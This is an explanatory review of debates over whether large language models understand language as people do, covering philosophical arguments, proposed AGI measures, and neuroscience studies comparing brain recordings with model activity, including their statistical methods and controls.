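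The machine in Block's thought experiment lacks intelligence because it only retrieves stored conversations. Searle's Chinese room argument, by contrast, sets no limit on how sophisticated the rules can be. It therefore applies directly to LLMs, since everything an LLM does is arithmetic that a person could in principle do by hand.

Searle's critics usually answer that the man in the Chinese room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. But if asked what the last question had been about, this man could give a good answer in Chinese and none in English. A critic can say that he now contains a second system, whose knowledge he cannot access.

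In Searle's Chinese room, the man's ignorance shows only that whoever carries out the steps need not understand the conversation, and Searle wanted to show more than that. We feel that there is nobody else to do the understanding because we picture a man with a book, which misleads us about scale. An LLM that uses each of its 100 billion parameters once per token needs about 100 billion multiplications per token. At one multiplication a second, the man would take more than 3,000 years to produce a single word or part of a word. Searle's critics still have to explain what about the whole system amounts to understanding, because Searle questioned whether good answers are enough.

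Searle's argument, if it works, supports a definition of understanding that includes a condition on the physical level in Marr's scheme. He considered a program that imitates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and denied that this would be enough for understanding. He thought that brains produce understanding through their physical powers, much as leaves photosynthesise through theirs, and he allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have equivalent powers. The condition is therefore not specifically human, and it doesn't require machines to use our algorithms. The argument counts equally against a computer that adds by carrying the 1 and against Claude 3.5 Haiku.

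### Taking part in human practices

Rejecting Searle's conclusion still leaves open the question of what gives the characters their meaning. One answer, from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, is that words get their meaning from the shared activities in which people use them. The ability-based account of understanding also draws on Wittgenstein, but it requires only that a system use words correctly. On the more social reading, whether a use is correct depends on a community whose members correct one another.

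Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) develops this reading using the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. A doctor who tells a patient "It's pneumonia" takes on a commitment. Colleagues can ask for her reasons, and if she has none, she loses some of her right to be believed. When an LLM produces the same sentence, its readers decide whether it is correct, the people who act on it are responsible for the results, and it has no practical standing until someone takes it up. Fenoglio holds that these three facts are features of the arrangement between people and the model, and would stay the same however capable the model became.

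Fenoglio cites research that seems to count against this view, in which models could estimate what they knew, predict their own behaviour and sometimes, though very unreliably, notice a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. Fenoglio replies that these findings concern causes inside the system, whereas making a commitment requires a position among others who can challenge and sanction you. No behaviour can show that a system occupies such a position, and Fenoglio says that this is deliberate. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) makes the related argument that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and so does not belong mainly to individuals.

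The argument's weakness is that a person can lose standing without losing understanding. If a medical board suspends a doctor, nobody is entitled to rely on her diagnoses, but she still understands pneumonia as well as she did before. A defender can reply that she acquired her understanding through years of correction by teachers and colleagues. But that reply is about where understanding comes from, and an LLM partly meets the same condition, since people wrote the text it learned from and often rated its answers. Fenoglio in fact regards the question of whether LLMs understand as secondary to the question of where meaning arises. The argument is more convincing about who is responsible for a model's output than about what the model understands.

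This definition is human-centred in an unusual way, because it requires taking part in a practice, regardless of how the participant thinks. Block's Martians could qualify by trading and arguing with us, while a perfect copy of a human brain that had never dealt with anyone might not.

### Human and machine judgement, stage by stage

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue more directly that processing matters. They divide human judgement into seven stages, match each to a counterpart in an LLM, and find what they call a fault line at every stage.

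| Fault line | Stage in people | Counterpart in an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Sensory and social information | Text prompt |
| Parsing | Making sense of a scene or situation | Splitting text into tokens |
| Experience | Memory, intuitions and learned concepts | Patterns in the numbers that represent words |
| Motivation | Emotion, motivation and goals | Statistical inference through the layers |
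| Causality | Reasoning and combining information | Combining the text in the context |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own confidence and errors | Forced confidence and invented facts |
| Value | Judgement in the light of values | Prediction of probable text |

They conclude that LLMs do not form beliefs. They also warn of "Epistemia", in which users accept a plausible-sounding answer instead of evaluating the evidence, and so feel they know something they have not judged for themselves. This can happen even when the answer is true, if the user accepts it because it reads well.

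In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, another reply to the *Nature* comment, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a study that provides the best evidence that people and LLMs can produce similar outputs through different processes. People and LLMs rated the reliability of the same news sources under the same conditions, and their final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings, even if the input said that the matter was uncertain. The difference in process matters here because it helps to predict when people and models will disagree.

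Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about plausible answers but argue that the comparison behind it is badly formed. It compares a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that catch mistakes with a bare model, without the users, search tools and organisations that surround it in practice. Much of the contrast follows from that choice. People working alone also confuse correlation with cause and express more confidence than they should, and science is reliable largely because of records, replication and criticism. Cabitza and Colombo also doubt that the stages of human and model processing correspond. They think that splitting text into tokens is no more a counterpart of perceiving a situation than moving a pen is a counterpart of interpreting the law, even though moving the pen is necessary for writing a legal argument.

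The technical details support them on this last point. Some of the seven entries in the table's right-hand column overlap rather than describing successive steps. An LLM combines the text in its context while it performs inference through its layers, so the entries for motivation and causality describe largely the same computation. Tokenisation comes before nearly all the processing that could distinguish a threat from a joke, so comparing it with human perception is a bit like comparing the retina with the whole visual system.

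But the objection does not rule out every comparison. The news study gave people and models the same task and materials and still found a difference. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc's main mistake is to present the differences as fixed by the architecture. For example, they hold that LLMs lack metacognition entirely, but the studies Fenoglio cites suggest a limited and unreliable form of it. Their fault lines are more useful as a list of places to look for failures. This uses the human standard as evidence, and each item needs its own test.

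### LLMs as models of the human mind

Whether LLMs think as people do matters to psychologists because some now use LLMs in place of human participants or as theories of cognition. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest warn that both practices are mistaken.

Defenders of human-centred standards mainly argue that predicting behaviour does not explain it. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Guest points out that people made tide tables long before they knew what caused the tides, and nobody thinks the tables explain them. A network may likewise predict what people will do without helping to explain why they do it. Van Rooij and Guest apply the same argument to networks whose internal activity correlates with brain recordings. They note that the parts of a digital clock correlate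 with those of an analogue clock, even though the two work quite differently.

They also make the much stronger claim that no feasible amount of training could produce a machine with human-level cognition. This rests on a proof that they published with four colleagues in 2024. The proof imagines an engineer who can sample human behaviour freely and wants to find a program *A* that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

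Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the behaviours that would be human-like in *s*. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink, but not too fast, as the descriptions of situations grow longer. So the program only has to do slightly better than chance. Van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues argue that an efficient way of finding such programs could also be used to tell, from samples of data, whether a short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Since computer scientists regard this second problem as intractable, learning to behave like a human must be intractable too.

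Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the 2024 proof. The proof works only if the learning method has to succeed on any data that a computer can efficiently generate, but human behaviour is far more structured than that. Chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regular patterns that suitable networks exploit. Without accounting for such structure, the same reasoning would show that nobody could train a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which researchers have done, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. Guerzhoy concludes that the proof does not show human-level AI to be impossible, but does not claim to have proved that it is possible.

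The point about prediction still holds, and researchers who are more hopeful about LLMs largely accept it. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), Shah, Warstadt and colleagues agree that a match in behaviour is not enough, and set out what else a researcher needs. Their running example is a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, which other researchers had translated into digits so that LLMs could take it. After adapting a task like this, the researcher has to say which feature of the model corresponds to which human measure. They might suppose, for example, that a longer chain of written reasoning corresponds to a longer response time. The researcher then compares the details, such as which problems cause errors, and finally varies the model to see which of its features the match depends on. A match can disappear when the researcher chooses a different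 correspondence, so Shah and colleagues treat it as a fact about the model and the chosen correspondence together. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Michael Frank and Noah Goodman argue that modern networks can serve as scientific models of mind because they can process the same stimuli that people experience.

None of this settles what a machine understands. If understanding doesn't have to take a human form, an LLM can be a poor theory of how humans play chess and still understand chess. The argument about prediction limits how a human standard can be used as evidence, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons.

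### Relying on a machine

People rely on LLMs for advice about their health, work and money, and to do so sensibly they have to predict when the advice will be good. They are used to predicting other people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the idea that humans evolved to attribute beliefs and intentions because doing so helped them anticipate what others would do. If a machine had the same combinations of abilities as people, and misunderstood things in the same ways, its users could predict it using a skill they already have. This seems a good reason to value human-like machines.

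Users need predictability, however, and a machine can be predictable without being human-like. We trust a pocket calculator more than a mathematician to do long division. Cabitza and Colombo mention telescopes, databases and statistical procedures, none of which perceives, remembers or understands as a person does. People can depend on them because other people have specified what goes in, checked what comes out and taken responsibility for the results.

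A model's partial resemblance to people can also make our predictions about it less accurate. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent language, as people see faces in clouds. Confidence can mislead people in a similar way. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc describe a mock trial in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible, and a later study in which participants trusted a highly confident eyewitness over a cautious one until experience taught them to discount misplaced confidence. Among people, fluency and confidence are at least rough signs of knowledge. A model can produce both on any subject, so a user who takes them as signs of knowledge may place the most trust in its least reliable answers.

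The argument from reliance therefore most strongly supports using human cognition to design tests. Testers should find out what users will infer from a good answer and then check whether the inference holds. If a model explains a diagnosis well, for instance, they could remove a crucial test result and see whether the model detects that it is missing. Predictability would be a strange definition of understanding, because it depends partly on the user. People who work with a model every day get better at guessing where it will fail, even though the model's understanding has not improved.

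### A measure built on human abilities

The most detailed attempt to use human cognition as a standard for machines is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The abilities it measures come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests whose scores rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

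| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

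These scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but the uneven profile is instructive. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. The total also depends on how the ten scores are combined, since multiplying them instead of adding them would give both models zero.

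The measure reflects human abilities less closely than it may seem to. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from the psychological literature, including smell, touch and movement, though it still used the ten abilities and the 2025 scores in November 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical abilities to measure the mind and not the body, which is a reasonable choice but not one that follows from human psychology.

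Other researchers soon offered alternatives, including *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) and the cognitive framework of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) credits the ten-ability definition with fixing its list in advance, so that nobody can later narrow it to suit a favoured system. It also finds two gaps in the definition, which measures coverage of many areas without requiring a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions, and leaves unclear whether success counts if a person has to prompt the system.

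Another difficulty is that the groupings describe how abilities vary among people. A test that measures one ability in people may, like the bar exam, measure something else in an LLM. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, but they still have to assume that each test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to requiring human-like processing when they discuss workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A model that cannot store new memories can keep a long record of earlier work in its context, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They think such methods create a false impression of generality. They also say that long contexts require a lot of computation and will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. The second claim is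 a prediction about performance, which a model that kept good enough notes could prove wrong. Their complaint would be mechanistic chauvinism if it were only that people do not remember in this way.

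## Brain recordings and language models: how similarity is measured and what was found

Both sides of the argument about human-centred standards tend to assume that LLMs process language very differently from people. Neuroscientists have tested this assumption by recording people's brain activity while they read or listen, giving a model the same words, and comparing the recordings with the model's internal activity. Since 2021 several groups have reported a close match, but "match" has a technical meaning here that is easy to misread.

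The recordings come from three main methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. It locates activity fairly well but times it poorly, because the blood response peaks about six seconds after the word that caused it. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head. It times activity to within milliseconds but locates it less exactly. Electrocorticography (ECoG) both locates and times activity well, because the electrodes lie on the brain itself. ECoG studies are small because only patients who already need such electrodes, usually for epilepsy, can take part.

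### From a sentence to a brain score

Most of these studies use an encoding model, a statistical model that predicts brain responses from a network's internal activity. Suppose volunteers read 300 sentences in a scanner. The researchers give the same sentences to an LLM and save the activity of one of its layers, so that each sentence has one list of numbers from the LLM and another from the brain. For each voxel, they use regression to find a weighted sum of the LLM's numbers that approximates the voxel's responses. If a voxel responds more strongly to sentences about people, and some of the LLM's units are also more active for those sentences, those units will get more weight.

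The researchers fit the weights on most of the sentences, say 240, and use them to predict the responses to the other 60. The raw brain score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses to those 60 sentences, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Scoring on new sentences is essential because a regression with more weights than training sentences can reproduce the training responses exactly, noise included, and still fail to predict responses to new sentences. A layer of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these studies, has 1,600 units, so the regression has 1,600 adjustable weights and only 240 training sentences.

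To reduce this problem, many researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, give the formula for the weights as

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X contains the model's activity, with a row for each word or sentence and a column for each unit. Y contains the brain responses to the same words or sentences, with a column for each voxel, electrode or sensor. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero, which worsens the fit to the training data but often improves predictions of new data. Researchers choose λ by trying many values using only the training data.

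Researchers use only weighted sums because a more powerful method could do much of the language processing itself, and they would then learn little about the LLM from a high score. A good score from a weighted sum means that the model's activity already contains information related to the brain's response, in a form that needs little further processing.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of how someone processes language would not predict brain recordings perfectly, because the recordings also contain the effects of small movements, stray thoughts and the equipment. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach with those recordings. They often do this by predicting one participant's responses from those of other people who read or heard the same sentences.

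Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.50. The model then reaches 0.30/0.50, or 60%, of the ceiling. But the share of variance a prediction explains is the square of its correlation. The model explains 0.30² = 0.09 of the variance, and the best possible model would explain 0.50² = 0.25, so the model accounts for 0.09/0.25, or 36%, of the explainable variance. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes the 60% for a share of the variance will overestimate how well the model predicts the recordings.

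The ceiling is also only an estimate. In Caucheteux and King's MEG data it was 0.020, and one model scored 0.041, about twice as high. This can happen because other people's recordings are noisy too, and no two brains respond in quite the same way. A model that reaches 100% of such a ceiling predicts someone's responses about as well as other people's brains do, though there may still be more to explain.

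### Comparing without a regression

Representational similarity analysis compares the brain and the model without fitting any weights. For every pair of sentences, researchers measure how much the brain's responses to the two differ, which gives 29,403 differences for 243 sentences. They do the same with the model's activity, then score how well the two sets of differences agree. The score is high if, for example, both the brain and the model respond similarly to "The dog barked" and "The puppy yelped" but quite differently to "The bank raised its rates."

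The method has no weights to fit, so a good score cannot come from a flexible regression that picks out a few useful units. But it normally counts every unit equally, so a model can score badly if the relevant information is in only a small part of its activity. Researchers often use the method as a check on encoding models.

### The first large comparisons

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) did more than any other study to establish the field. Earlier researchers had usually compared one or a few models with a single set of brain recordings. This study compared 43 models with three sets, and GPT-2 XL matched the recordings best overall.

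| Recordings | Participants | Noise ceiling | GPT-2 XL's score as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading short passages | 10 | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| ECoG, reading separate sentences | 5 | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI, listening to five-minute stories | 5 | 0.20 | 32% |

Schrimpf and colleagues divided each correlation by its ceiling without squaring it, so the 32% for stories corresponds to only about 10% of the explainable variance. The ceilings are also low. A perfect score on the short passages is a raw correlation of 0.32, which means the model predicts about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. By comparison, the ceiling for recordings from single cells in monkeys' visual systems can reach 0.82. The near-perfect scores are therefore impressive given the available data, but the models still leave most of the recorded activity unexplained.

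Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44). Brain scores showed no such relationship with skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar or deciding whether two sentences mean the same. Models with higher brain scores were also better at predicting how long 179 other people took to read each word of a story. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimised for prediction. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* offers a rival explanation, that models fit brain data because they discover useful features of language.

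Before training, when its connection strengths were still random, GPT-2 XL reached about 51% of the ceiling, averaged over the three datasets. This result was harder to interpret, but Schrimpf and colleagues took it to mean that a network's architecture itself contributes to the match. They described predictive networks as "viable hypotheses" about how the brain processes language, though they accepted that any single model was surely oversimplified.

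### Predicting the next word

If the brain predicts upcoming words, its activity should show signs of a word before the speaker says it. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues looked for such signs in nine epilepsy patients with ECoG electrodes who listened to a half-hour podcast (*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, 2022).

They first measured behaviour by having groups of 50 other people go through a transcript and guess each next word. On average, 28% of people guessed correctly, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. The share of people who guessed a word had a correlation of 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it. When a man in the story put down cookies to entice some animals, GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82, and "monkeys" was also people's most common guess.

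The patients' brain activity contained information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before it began. This is weak evidence of prediction, because neighbouring words are related and the activity might reflect only the words already heard. The cases in which GPT-2 predicted the wrong word are more persuasive, because brain activity contained information about the predicted word before the actual word began, and about the actual word afterwards. Activity also rose about 400 milliseconds after the start of a word to which GPT-2 had assigned a low probability.

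The recordings also reflected context. GPT-2 represents each word as a set of numbers that depend on the text before it. These numbers predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere. Activity at 71 of those electrodes had shown no significant link to an older kind of representation, which gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears. When the researchers swapped GPT-2's numbers between different occurrences of the same word, the predictions became substantially worse.

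Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and models share three computational principles: both predict the next word, compare that prediction with the actual word, and represent words in context. They added that the two do not necessarily carry out these computations in similar ways, since a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, processes many words in parallel while the brain processes them largely one at a time. In Marr's terms, the shared principles mainly describe the task and leave much of the algorithm unspecified. The paper also states that such models "cannot think, understand or generate new meaningful ideas". That claim concerned the models of 2022, and the recordings did not test it.

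### Better models and less brain-like ones

Schrimpf and colleagues compared models that differed in size, design and training text all at once, so it is difficult to tell what produced a high score. Caucheteux and King instead trained their own models, using 36 designs and the same Dutch Wikipedia text, and saved about 100 versions of each model during training. They compared these versions with recordings of 102 people reading Dutch sentences, a far larger group than in the other studies.

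The raw scores were small, at around 0.05, partly because Caucheteux and King averaged over the whole brain, including areas that hardly respond to language, and the fMRI ceiling was itself only 0.060. With so many participants, they could still show that the scores were well above chance. How well a model predicted words was the best indicator of its brain score, ahead of its design and amount of training.

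But the relationship broke down among the best predictors. Among models that predicted the next word, fMRI scores peaked in versions that got 32% of words right and were significantly lower in the best versions, which got 46% right. Caucheteux and King suspected that the best versions had become too specialised in a task that is only part of what the brain does with language. They therefore concluded that models and brains converge only partially, and that the major challenge is to identify the remaining differences. Their models had at most 12 layers, so the turning point may not carry over to today's much larger LLMs, but the result shows that a model can get better at a task without becoming more like the brain.

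### The order of layers and the order of brain responses

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues published *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* in November 2025. News coverage the following January reported that the brain processes speech in a sequence much like that of an LLM's layers (Space Daily, *In January 2026, scientists reported that the human brain processes spoken language*, 2026). The research brings the comparison closer to the level of the algorithm because it compares the order of the steps as well as the information involved.

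The 2025 paper covers the same podcast and the same number of epilepsy patients, nine, as in 2022. The number of electrodes in each hemisphere also matches, so the paper very probably reanalyzes the earlier recordings and is not an independent replication. The researchers built a separate encoding model for each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers at every 25-millisecond step from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They then noted when each layer's predictions were most accurate.

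In Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe long associated with language, the early layers' predictions were best around the time the word began, and the later layers' were best after that. The correlation between a layer's position and the time of its best prediction was 0.85 in Broca's area, and 0.92 and 0.93 in two regions of the temporal lobe. In one of these, the temporal pole, the first layer's predictions were best about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last layer's about 400 milliseconds after. The researchers found the same pattern with Llama 2, a newer model from Meta.

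These correlations measure how consistently the peaks come in order, so they can be high even if no layer predicts the recordings well. Brain scores, which measure how well each layer predicts the recordings, were still highest in the middle layers. The 48 layers are also not 48 independent pieces of evidence, because each layer only adjusts the output of the one before, which makes neighbouring layers much alike.

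Goldstein and colleagues considered a simpler explanation for the ordering: early layers might represent the previous word, late layers the current word, and the layers in between a mixture of the two. They tested this by creating 10,000 sets of artificial layers, each blending the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers matched the timing of the brain's responses significantly better. They also tried representations based on traditional linguistics, with separate levels for speech sounds, parts of words, grammar and meaning. These levels did not match the timing of brain activity, although the researchers acknowledged that another version of them might.

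The models in the study received a transcript, so they had no sounds to process, and the brain region nearest the auditory cortex showed no clear ordering. The study therefore does not support the early stages of the progression from sound to meaning that Space Daily says brain and model share. The evidence for the higher regions comes from few electrodes, with only six in the temporal pole. *Author Correction* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2026) later fixed the colours in one figure but changed none of the results.

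The researchers call the findings evidence of "shared computational principles" but also describe a difference in how the steps take place. The model processes a word layer by layer, while the corresponding steps in the brain seem to happen one after another within a single region. They suggest that a recurrent network, which repeatedly feeds its output back into itself, might therefore resemble the brain more closely. They also mention recent work which found that a layer's function can change with the input. A match between the order of the layers and the order of brain responses therefore does not identify what happens at each step. A July 2026 review, *Linguistics and human brain*, still describes it as a matter of debate whether LLMs share the brain's hierarchical computation or merely produce similar behaviour.

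### Is the match specific to language?

A high brain score might have little to do with language, because perhaps any large network that has learned to fill in gaps in a sequence would produce activity complex enough to predict brain recordings. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested this with three models that fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Their architecture and training task resemble those of language models that fill in missing words, but they were never trained on text.

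Parra used recordings of six people reading 243 sentences. These recordings were part of the dataset on which GPT-2 XL had come close to the ceiling. The protein models scored at most 0.03 of the ceiling, compared with 0.23 for the weakest of the comparable language models and 0.65 for the best language model of any type. Parra concluded that exposure to language is critical and that the match cannot be a by-product of the training task.

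This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that an untrained GPT-2 XL reaches about half the ceiling. If a match required exposure to language, a network with random connections should do as badly as the protein models. Differences in the two studies' procedures may explain some of the discrepancy, but the models' vocabularies probably matter too. Even an untrained language model has a separate list of numbers for each English token, so sentences that share words produce related activity. A protein model's vocabulary consists mainly of letters that stand for amino acids, so the model may be unable to tell most English words apart. Its low score could then result as much from its vocabulary as from its training. A cleaner test would keep the English vocabulary and change only the training, for example by training a model on scrambled text.

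Parra also removed the signals that mark each word's position in the sentence. This lowered brain scores by up to 0.4, with the largest drops in models that process text from left to right. So the match depends on more than which words a sentence contains. But some drop was likely anyway, because the models had never run without those signals.

### Training a model to lose its match with the brain

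All of these studies measure a match without changing it, so they cannot establish whether the match affects how well the model works. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to test this by removing the match. They used small versions of the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and fMRI recordings of people reading either a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme.

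Merlin and Toneva gave each model two training goals at once. The model had to keep predicting words in the story, while a small add-on learned to predict the brain recordings from the model's activity. In ordinary training, both the add-on and the model would change to improve the predictions of the recordings. Merlin and Toneva reversed the signal that passed from the add-on to the model, so as the add-on got better at finding information related to the brain, the model changed to make that information harder to find.

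This procedure might damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained a second set of models in the same way, but shuffled the brain scans so that they no longer corresponded to the text. They compared the two sets only where the procedure had worked, meaning that the first set predicted brain activity significantly worse but words about equally well.

They then compared the models on more than 200 language datasets. For each one, they used a simple classifier to predict some property of a sentence from the model's activity, such as whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical. Overall, the models that had lost their match with the brain did significantly worse. The gap appeared in all five areas tested (grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts) and was largest for grammar and meaning.

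The results varied by model and story. When Merlin and Toneva averaged over all combinations of the two, the differences within the five areas were not statistically significant, though all five were significant for BERT trained on *Harry Potter*. GPT-2 narrowly missed significance overall on *Harry Potter*, and its results on the radio stories were inconsistent because the procedure had removed less of the match. In the opposite experiment, models trained to better predict brain activity outperformed those trained on shuffled scans in every setting and outperformed the original models in most settings.

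Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is crucial for linguistic competence, though they also describe their results more cautiously as initial evidence. Their experiment goes beyond correlation because they changed the models' alignment and observed the effects. The models that lost alignment could still predict the next word of the story about as well as before, but a simple classifier could read linguistic properties from their activity less easily. Whether that counts as a loss of competence depends on how much weight one gives to each kind of test.

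It is also unclear what the training removed. Brain responses to a sentence depend on its words, grammar and meaning, so information that helps to predict those responses will often be about the sentence itself. If voxels respond differently to singular and plural nouns, training can reduce a model's match with the brain by obscuring the difference between singular and plural, and the model will then do worse on tests of agreement. Any system that handles English needs that information, however the system works. The shuffled scans do not control for this, because they bear no relation to the text and so training with them does not target any particular linguistic information. A stronger control would remove a similar amount of linguistic information that does not help to predict brain activity. If models trained this way did just as badly on the language tests, the damage would come from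 losing information about language, and the match with the brain would have no special importance.

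## Brain recordings and language models: what the controls show

A model's brain score can be high for reasons that have little to do with language. Responses recorded a few seconds apart tend to be alike, long sentences affect the brain differently from short ones, and some similarity measures give high scores to unrelated data. To test these explanations, researchers build a predictor that contains only the suspected feature, or break the link between the recordings and the text, and see how high the score still is.

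### Training and testing on the same passage

In their 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues chose at random which responses to hold back for testing. The regression could therefore be trained on the second and fourth sentences of a passage and tested on the third. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, showed how much easier this makes the task. Participants saw the sentences of a passage only seconds apart, so the responses to the second and fourth already predict the response to the third well.

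To measure the effect of choosing test sentences at random, the researchers used a predictor that contains no information about words. It gives each sentence a list of numbers that overlaps with the lists for nearby sentences in the same passage, but not with the lists for any other passage. With randomly chosen test sentences, this predictor beat GPT-2 XL on the fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, where GPT-2 XL had come close to the noise ceiling. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one of that dataset's two experiments and 63% in the other. When the researchers held out whole passages for testing, the predictor was useless, because it contains nothing that carries over to a new passage.

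Choosing test sentences at random also affected which layers of GPT-2 XL looked most like the brain. The early and late layers scored highest with random sentences, but the middle layers scored highest when the test used whole passages.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to more than 40 models and checked the 2021 study's main results on that study's three datasets. This time they held out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing.

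| Result from 2021 | With the stricter test |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL predicts the recordings better than chance | Holds |
| Models that use context beat fixed word representations | Holds |
| GPT-type models beat models that read text in both directions | Does not hold |
| Models rank similarly across the three datasets | Does not hold among models that use context |
| Better next-word prediction goes with higher brain scores | Does not hold among models that use context |

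The supposed advantage of GPT-type models also came from how the 2021 study represented each sentence in the passages, which was by the model's activity at the final full stop. With this method, GPT-type models significantly outperformed models that process text in both directions in 51% of comparisons, even under the stricter test. The figure fell below 10% when Hadidi and colleagues averaged or added up the activity over the whole sentence.

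### Sentence length and position

GPT-2 XL still predicts responses to new passages. To find out which information it uses, Feghhi and colleagues began with the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's place in the passage, two features that involve no understanding of language. They then added more complex features one at a time and calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT-2 XL each set of features could also explain.

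| Features | Experiment with 384 sentences | Experiment with 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus fixed word representations | 81% | 90% |
| Plus word senses (a mouse as animal or device) | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Most of GPT-2 XL's success on these recordings therefore overlaps with information about length, position and individual words. The model's use of context, which is what makes an LLM interesting as a model of comprehension, adds fairly little. Hadidi and colleagues found much the same on the other two datasets. Position and word rate (the number of words presented per recorded response) alone accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one and nearly 100% in the other.

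These percentages measure overlap, which does not show that a brain response is *about* position. In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of a sentence. A variable that counts words will predict that rise, so subtracting it may remove some language processing too. The small datasets may also put GPT-2 XL at a disadvantage, because a regression can fit noise more easily with its 1,600 units than with a handful of simple features.

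The controls count more strongly against the results from untrained networks. Schrimpf and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-2 XL scored surprisingly well, and inferred that its architecture is itself somewhat brain-like. But in both fMRI experiments on passages, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for at least 98% of what the untrained network explained. Feghhi and colleagues explain how random connections can carry this information. One step in each layer turns numbers that average zero into numbers that average slightly more than zero, so the activity summed over a sentence is larger when the sentence is longer. The network also adds a set of numbers specific to each word position, which makes sentences at the same place in different passages produce similar activity.

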